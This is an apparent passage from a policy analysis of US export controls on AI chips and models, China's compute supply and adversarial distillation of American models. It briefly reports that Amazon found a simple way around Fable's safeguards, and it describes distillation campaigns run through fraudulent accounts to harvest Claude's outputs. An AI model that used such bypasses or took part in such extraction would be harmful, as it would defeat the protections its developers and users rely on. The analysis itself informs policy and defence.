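BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought existing law was insufficient. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the November rule.

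BIS can answer that it is still regulating chips. It requires licences for some chip exports and some changes in how chips are used abroad, and the rental contract only determines which of these need a licence. That argument looks stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and now wants to rent out.

BIS's reading of "for an entity" is harder to defend. BIS maintains that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that themselves receive the chips, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. On that reading, the suppliers of some data centres have been violating the rule for three years, while BIS's own guidance on cloud computing suggested the opposite.

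There was also disagreement within the government. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. A court ruling against BIS could reopen the rental route, at least until Congress acted.

### From chips to models

The Diffusion Rule was the first attempt to control models as well as chips. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced this requirement, and the November 2026 rule removed it from the regulations.

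The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic controlled access to models directly. The company needed a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with extra safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way around those safeguards, and that Anthropic called the method simple and no worse than the weaknesses of other public models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

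The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the order four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of Fable or Mythos no longer needed a licence, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. No general control on model weights remains, but the department kept the power to issue another such order.

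Unlike the chip rules, which distinguish between China and American allies, the order cut off both. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Such orders would be hard to reconcile with the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes.

### The bills before Congress

Three chip bills are close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to include them. Both chambers must still pass the final text, and the president must sign it.

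| Bill | What it would do | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access abroad | Cleared for the final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips | Cleared for the final defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then impose US controls on their companies | Cleared for the final defense bill |
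| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access to chips | Passed the House but not enacted |

The MATCH Act would end US deference to Dutch and Japanese rules. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then apply US controls to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have barred these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would let them apply for American permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has economic as well as diplomatic reasons to resist.

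Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be impossible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own software for locating chips. A tracker could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not who was renting it while it was in Malaysia.

The OVERWATCH Act has changed since it was introduced. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a House version that would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them. According to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026), the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the three bills. In 2025, Nvidia helped defeat an earlier bill that would have given American customers first claim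 on its chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it.

The OVERWATCH Act would mainly change who decides whether China can buy Blackwell chips. BIS already presumes denial of export licenses for them, and Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have them. But he showed with the H200 that a president can turn a presumption of denial into permission within weeks. During the Act's 18-month ban, allowing Blackwell sales would take an act of Congress. As Eastland describes it, the ban starts with Blackwell, so sales of the H200 could still resume.

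## How much computing power Chinese developers still obtain

Premise 4 also depends on how much computing power Chinese developers actually obtain. They have four sources: chips they buy lawfully, smuggled chips, chips they rent abroad and chips made in China. No government publishes a full count, so researchers assemble one from company accounts, indictments, news reports and trade figures.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. This unit allows different chips to be added together by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Chip designers had by then sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

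A second ChinaTalk article started from demand and also estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the estimate depends on an assumed utilization rate. The workloads in the article require only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which the article scales up by assuming that a fifth of China's chips are working at any given moment. If the true share were 10%, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

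### Chips bought lawfully

Lawful sales are the easiest of the four sources to count because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimated them at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly 1.5 million H20s make up about half of that total. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed undervalues the H20, which may be better than an H100 at running models for users.

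The count leaves out the H200s that Washington began to license in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026) estimated that the new policy could allow up to a million, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Few have reached the mainland. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so letting in the 600,000 would more than double China's lawful total.

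Chinese companies are also trying to buy weaker chips that the rules still allow. The Indian Express article *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for running models. Nvidia told its partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for.

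Prices also point to a shortage. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about $900,000 in late October 2026, roughly triple the price a year earlier. If smuggling, renting and Chinese factories had been meeting demand, the price should not have risen so far.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts smuggling up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch combined two calculations. The first starts with public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts those that may be false and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips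 each one sells, which gives 700,000.

Two unproven cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversion cases. In the larger case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but alleges that most of the rest went there too. Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

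The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not show where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

Other estimates overlap with Epoch's but are no more precise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. It raised its figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

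Trade records provide separate evidence about smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the larger cases, although countries' customs statistics often differ for innocent reasons.

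A smuggled chip may also be worth less than a licensed one because Nvidia will not service it. This matters most in a large cluster, where one faulty part can interrupt a training run.

### Rented chips

Renting was probably Chinese developers' largest source of computing power before the November 2026 rule. It is also the hardest to measure, because cloud companies do not say how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk ran a simulation based on reported projects and tender documents, with an allowance for undiscovered deals, and estimated the rented total at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

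King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range. She started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted those owned by companies that don't rent out chips, those sold to China, and those reserved for American AI developers. That left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could have been renting. Reported deals came to about 670,000, and she thinks the actual number is probably close to that.

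ByteDance is the most important customer in these estimates, and the largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's simulation is the size of the cluster that Oracle built for it in Johor, Malaysia. Sheehan and Singer report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance evidently found the distance manageable, although ChinaTalk doubted that distant data centres were much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, so this delay matters less.

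Some Chinese developers depend more on rented chips than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Other developers mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Moonshot therefore has more to lose from the new rule than DeepSeek.

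The rule could shrink this source considerably. Tencent's 15,000 B200s are about 45 times the limit above which a supplier now needs a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes spare capacity in Asian data centres since the rule came in, which suggests that some Chinese customers have already left.

Rental might also have grown much larger without the rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At about $40,000 each, that would buy 1.1 million to 1.55 million B300 chips. Nvidia expects to sell the hardware to other customers.

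### Why China makes so few advanced chips

ChinaTalk estimated the computing power of Chinese chips at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Chips designed by Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of this, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supplied the rest.

Many of these chips were designed in China but made elsewhere. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of the export rules. RAND estimates that their computing power equals that of about 1 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's total for all of Huawei's chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. China's past supply is therefore weak evidence of what its own factories can produce.

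The first obstacle for those factories is printing. A chip factory projects light through a pattern onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that China would probably have bought many of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines by now, at over $100 million each, if the Dutch government had allowed the sales. Without them, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

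According to Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC to remain at about half of TSMC's density until 2030.

Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but then yield becomes a problem. Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, it is roughly:

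yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield 12% on an AI die of 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for dies of 400 square millimetres. Huawei cut the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres. Huawei gets more working dies from each wafer (the disc of silicon on which a factory prints them), but each die has less computing power.

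SMIC could still print far more dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically, is the tighter limit. Without this memory, the processor die is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

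Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is quickly expanding its production of this memory from a small base. It was at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is projected to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

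*Escape Velocity*, from the advisory firm Futurum, is more optimistic and puts Chinese memory one generation behind, while Epoch puts it two behind. Whichever is right about quality, Huawei's problem in 2026 is mainly getting enough memory.

### Where the 4 per cent estimate comes from

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by McGuire that opposes the H200 sales Trump announced in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the published performance of each company's chips by the number he assumed the company would make.

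Anthropic does not mention that these are McGuire's high estimates for Huawei, which are less favorable to Anthropic's argument than his median ones. The high estimates assume 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice his median assumptions. Under the median assumptions, Huawei's share falls to 1% by 2027.

Epoch later reached a similar figure for 2026 by a different method. It estimated that Huawei could get enough memory from its suppliers to equip 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6%.

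Huawei's total still depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch expects about 430,000 of the chips to use stockpiled or previously smuggled memory and another 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 990,000 could use Chinese memory, but for 750,000 of them it would be a slower type that suits only some work. Each of the 990,000 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so Huawei's output without foreign memory would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's.

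Epoch also gives a figure of about 1% through 2028 that counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On this count, Nvidia's advantage is nearly 200-fold in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so it would still be about 100-fold ahead. Huawei would then benefit more from a better chip than from more memory.

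### Huawei's clusters and software

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips over a very fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system due at the end of 2026 links 8,192. On paper, the new system can do as many 4-bit calculations per second as about 17 racks of Nvidia's B300s. But chips at opposite ends of the system must communicate through shared links, which can become congested. Epoch thinks the system could perform well on mixture-of-experts models, whose parts developers can spread over many chips, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge.

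Chip supply also limits how many clusters Huawei can build. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei could build only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

Software is the other weakness. Programmers have spent many years adapting AI work to Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance.

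Chinese developers may be shifting to domestic chips for training. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek was said to be training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and that Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also describes Chinese chips as running popular models and beginning to train them.

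None of these reports states how many chips were used, how long the runs lasted or whether Nvidia chips did part of the work. But if the reports are right, Chinese chips are becoming more useful than their specifications suggest. Each large training run exposes faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia's software improved.

### What the four sources add up to

The table uses Epoch's estimate for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for everything else. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents and are for roughly the end of 2025.

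| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases | 395 | 460 | 570 |
| Smuggled chips | 290 | 660 | 1,600 |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
| Chinese chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| Total | 1,845 | 3,050 | 5,070 |
| Share of US computing power | 12% | 20% | 34% |

The last row assumes that the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China at 15% and the rest of the world at 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States. If American companies own all the rented chips and those chips are counted as China's, the high share rises to 38%. All four sources are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once, so the true range is probably narrower.

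Epoch AI estimates that Google has almost 4 million H100-equivalents in chips it designed itself, more than the central estimate for all of China.

China's share has probably fallen since. Nvidia is expected to produce more computing power in 2026 than the whole world had at the end of 2025, and most of that output goes to American companies. King projects that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, not counting what it rents.

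These figures help to explain another of Anthropic's claims, that stricter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes this to "one study", which it doesn't name in the text. The central estimates happen to give the same ratio. Without smuggled and rented chips, China would have had 1.36 million H100-equivalents, compared with 15 million for the United States. But stricter controls cannot remove chips that smugglers have already delivered, and including those lowers the ratio to a little over 7.

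If efficiency triples each year, the formula for converting a computing shortage into a time lag gives seven months for the present fivefold gap. An elevenfold gap would give nearly 11 months, just short of the 12 that Anthropic hopes for. The formula describes individual developers better than whole countries, but it suggests that closing the smuggling and rental routes could matter about as much as the entire gap the restrictions had left in place by the end of 2025.

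The restrictions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these would produce a 6.4-fold gap, with lower spending accounting for a factor of 4 and the restrictions for a factor of 1.6. The think tank Brookings also points to limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

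McGuire instead thinks Chinese companies spend little because they cannot get the chips. Three of them were prepared to spend $35 billion on workstation cards, which supports his view, since companies short of money would be unlikely to order so many second-best chips. The restrictions therefore probably explain more than a factor of 1.6, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

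Critics of the controls accept that China is short of chips now, but argue that the shortage is causing China's own chip industry to grow, and that this industry will end the shortage. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, says that Chinese makers of workstation chips have grown at an unprecedented rate since 2022.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips. The Made in China 2025 plan and the national chip investment fund began years before the 2022 controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes how one senior leader now oversees both science policy and the body that directs research money to technologies China lacks. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors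 by 2028. Some of this effort would have happened without the controls.

Export controls have given Huawei a new, guaranteed demand for its chips, which subsidies could not do while Alibaba and DeepSeek could still buy better ones from Nvidia. This demand brings Huawei revenue, and it gives its engineers demanding customers who find the faults in its CANN software. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that they expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the latest restrictions "a huge boost" to the switch.

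Beijing creates part of the demand for Huawei's chips by keeping H200s out, and it could continue to do so even if Washington lifted every restriction. Chinese buyers already want far more chips than anyone will sell them, so more demand will not raise Huawei's output until CXMT makes more memory.

The objection is stronger against the ban on selling chips, which sends customers to Huawei, than against the controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which stop Huawei from serving those customers. If ASML had been free to sell to SMIC since 2019, Chinese factories would very likely be making better chips today, whatever Nvidia was selling. Selling China chips but not machines would answer much of the objection, but it would give up the shortage that the safety argument depends on.

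Controls on chipmaking machines also push research towards methods they don't cover. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, which would raise density without extreme ultraviolet machines. The United States does not control most of the tools for bonding the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. But Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to stack denser layers two years earlier.

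### What output in 2027 would show

Because the foreign stockpile is gone, 2027 will be the first year in which Huawei's output depends mainly on Chinese factories and whatever memory smugglers bring in. McGuire's assumptions provide a benchmark for that output. If Huawei makes 2 million chips or fewer, guaranteed demand has not overcome the shortage of machines and memory. If it makes well over 4 million, mostly with Chinese memory, McGuire's high case was too low and the critics' view of Chinese industry looks much more plausible.

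If Huawei made more chips but fell further behind Nvidia, the result would partly support both sides. Huawei could double its output to 4 million chips and still drop from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's computing power, because Nvidia is growing faster. It would need to make about 8 million to stay at 4%. The percentage matters more for a safety argument that depends on a lead, while the number of chips matters more for estimating when China could build a particular dangerous model.

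Where the parts come from will matter as much as the number of chips, as the teardown of the 910C showed, and so will the work the chips do. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Even a very good year for Huawei would not prove that the controls caused it, because nobody can observe how many Ascend chips Huawei would have sold with Nvidia still in the market.

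## Whether curbing distillation would slow Chinese developers

A Chinese developer that cannot get enough chips can still pay to use an American company's model and train its own model on the answers. Premise 5 is that this practice, called distillation, does not make up for the lost computing power, or that governments and companies can curb it.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model (the teacher) to improve another model (the student). The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. Where possible, it also stores the reasoning traces, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. It then discards bad examples, for instance by running the code in each answer to see whether it works. Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's text one fragment at a time, a step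 called supervised fine-tuning.

When Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced the technique in 2015, the student learned more from each fragment. The teacher gives every possible next fragment w a probability p(w), and the student adjusts its own probabilities q(w) to minimise

−Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

This also teaches the student which alternatives the teacher nearly chose. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the finished text, so a distiller can only raise the probability of the fragment the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

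The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts, write practice tasks or clean existing training data. Lambert thinks most distillation is data processing of this kind, which many models could do.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A company that shrinks its own model to fit on a phone is doing authorised distillation. Adversarial distillation often involves hidden access and a breach of the model owner's terms.

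### What it cannot replace

A student model has to be competent before it can learn much from a teacher model, so its developer must first pretrain it on trillions of words of ordinary text.

Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's, and generating its own attempts takes most of the computing power. Both Lambert and Epoch AI conclude that Chinese developers still have to do this training themselves.

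Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. Training on the American model's answers does require them, but collecting the answers takes very few chips, since the American company's data centres do the computing. Lambert points out that a developer with more money than chips can buy computing power by renting a model, and that getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

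### How much computing power it saves

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek's R1 and several smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that were trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
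| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pretraining needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. This difference suggests that narrow tests are a poor guide to how much distillation helps across all of a model's abilities.

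There is little evidence of how much distillation helps with broader ability. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably has several times as many parameters as GPT-5-mini, yet people who compared their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. Epoch tentatively guesses from such cases that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

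If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of three, a tenfold shortage has the effect of a 3.3-fold one. The formula for turning a shortage into a lag then gives about 6 months instead of 11 if effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, and 5 instead of 10 if it grows fifteenfold. Distillation shortens the lag by the same number of months whatever the size of the shortage. On the same assumptions, the lag from China's fivefold national gap at the end of 2025 would fall from about seven months to little more than two.

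A two-month lag is probably too short to be realistic, because a distiller can't begin until the teacher model is on sale and then needs time to collect answers and train on them. Having to wait for the release is one reason an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, as ChinaTalk argues. If adopters hold a finished model back for three months of testing, distillers also have to wait three more months.

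A distilled model can also surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, which Lambert attributes partly to how well Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from early versions of Opus.

For the safety argument, the large savings on narrow skills may matter more than the average, because a model can help with a cyberattack without matching the frontier at everything. The White House has said that distilled models only appear comparable on selected tests, but *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of drawing on American models' cyber abilities to build the later GLM-5.3. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the US government's evaluators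 rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

### What the American companies report

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out in January 2025. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence of Chinese distillation campaigns. OpenAI reported attempts to use ChatGPT to recreate the whole process of training a model.

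Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February it attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed about 190 million more to five companies. The September counts cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average for each.

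| Company | February report | September report | Period of September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
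| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |

Not all of these exchanges produced training examples. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models and used Claude to help build its research infrastructure. Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and kept a portion for training. Some of the requests contained police data, passwords and company secrets.

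From the February figures, Lambert estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3's set of examples for supervised fine-tuning had 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He warned that volume is a crude measure, because data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse.

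On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. That order of magnitude is plausible, because Anthropic later reported turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from such networks.

The February report attributed few exchanges to DeepSeek, and some took this as evidence that distillation matters little. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, observed in July that DeepSeek made some of China's best models with far fewer exchanges than its rivals. The September report weakens this argument because it attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as the February report did in total, although DeepSeek had built its reputation well before July.

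### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies based on network addresses, account details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and reports from partners who saw the same activity. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, acknowledged in spring 2026 that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese developer.

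The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba did not immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The denials came from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the issue a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and a foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "unfounded accusations", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

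The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies on 8 September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which they called the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. They may have evidence that Anthropic lacks, but the advisory mainly gives conclusions, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out after that period, and well after R1 and V3.

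The advisory also states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Z.ai. The government's June order had limited Fable to a few days on sale before 1 July, and British and American testers were examining K3 later that month. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers at the end of K3's training, but had little time to build the model around them.

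Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) offers evidence independent of the accusers. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

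These documents show that Chinese developers openly train on American models' answers, but not who was behind the fraudulent accounts. Projects of a few thousand examples are also tiny compared with Anthropic's figures. Reuters found government policies that encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that tell companies to distil American models.

People still disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that the OpenAI executive Dean Ball also doubts that distillation is the main reason for recent advances. His doubt carries some weight because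 his employer would gain from blaming distillation.

### Whether the companies can stop it

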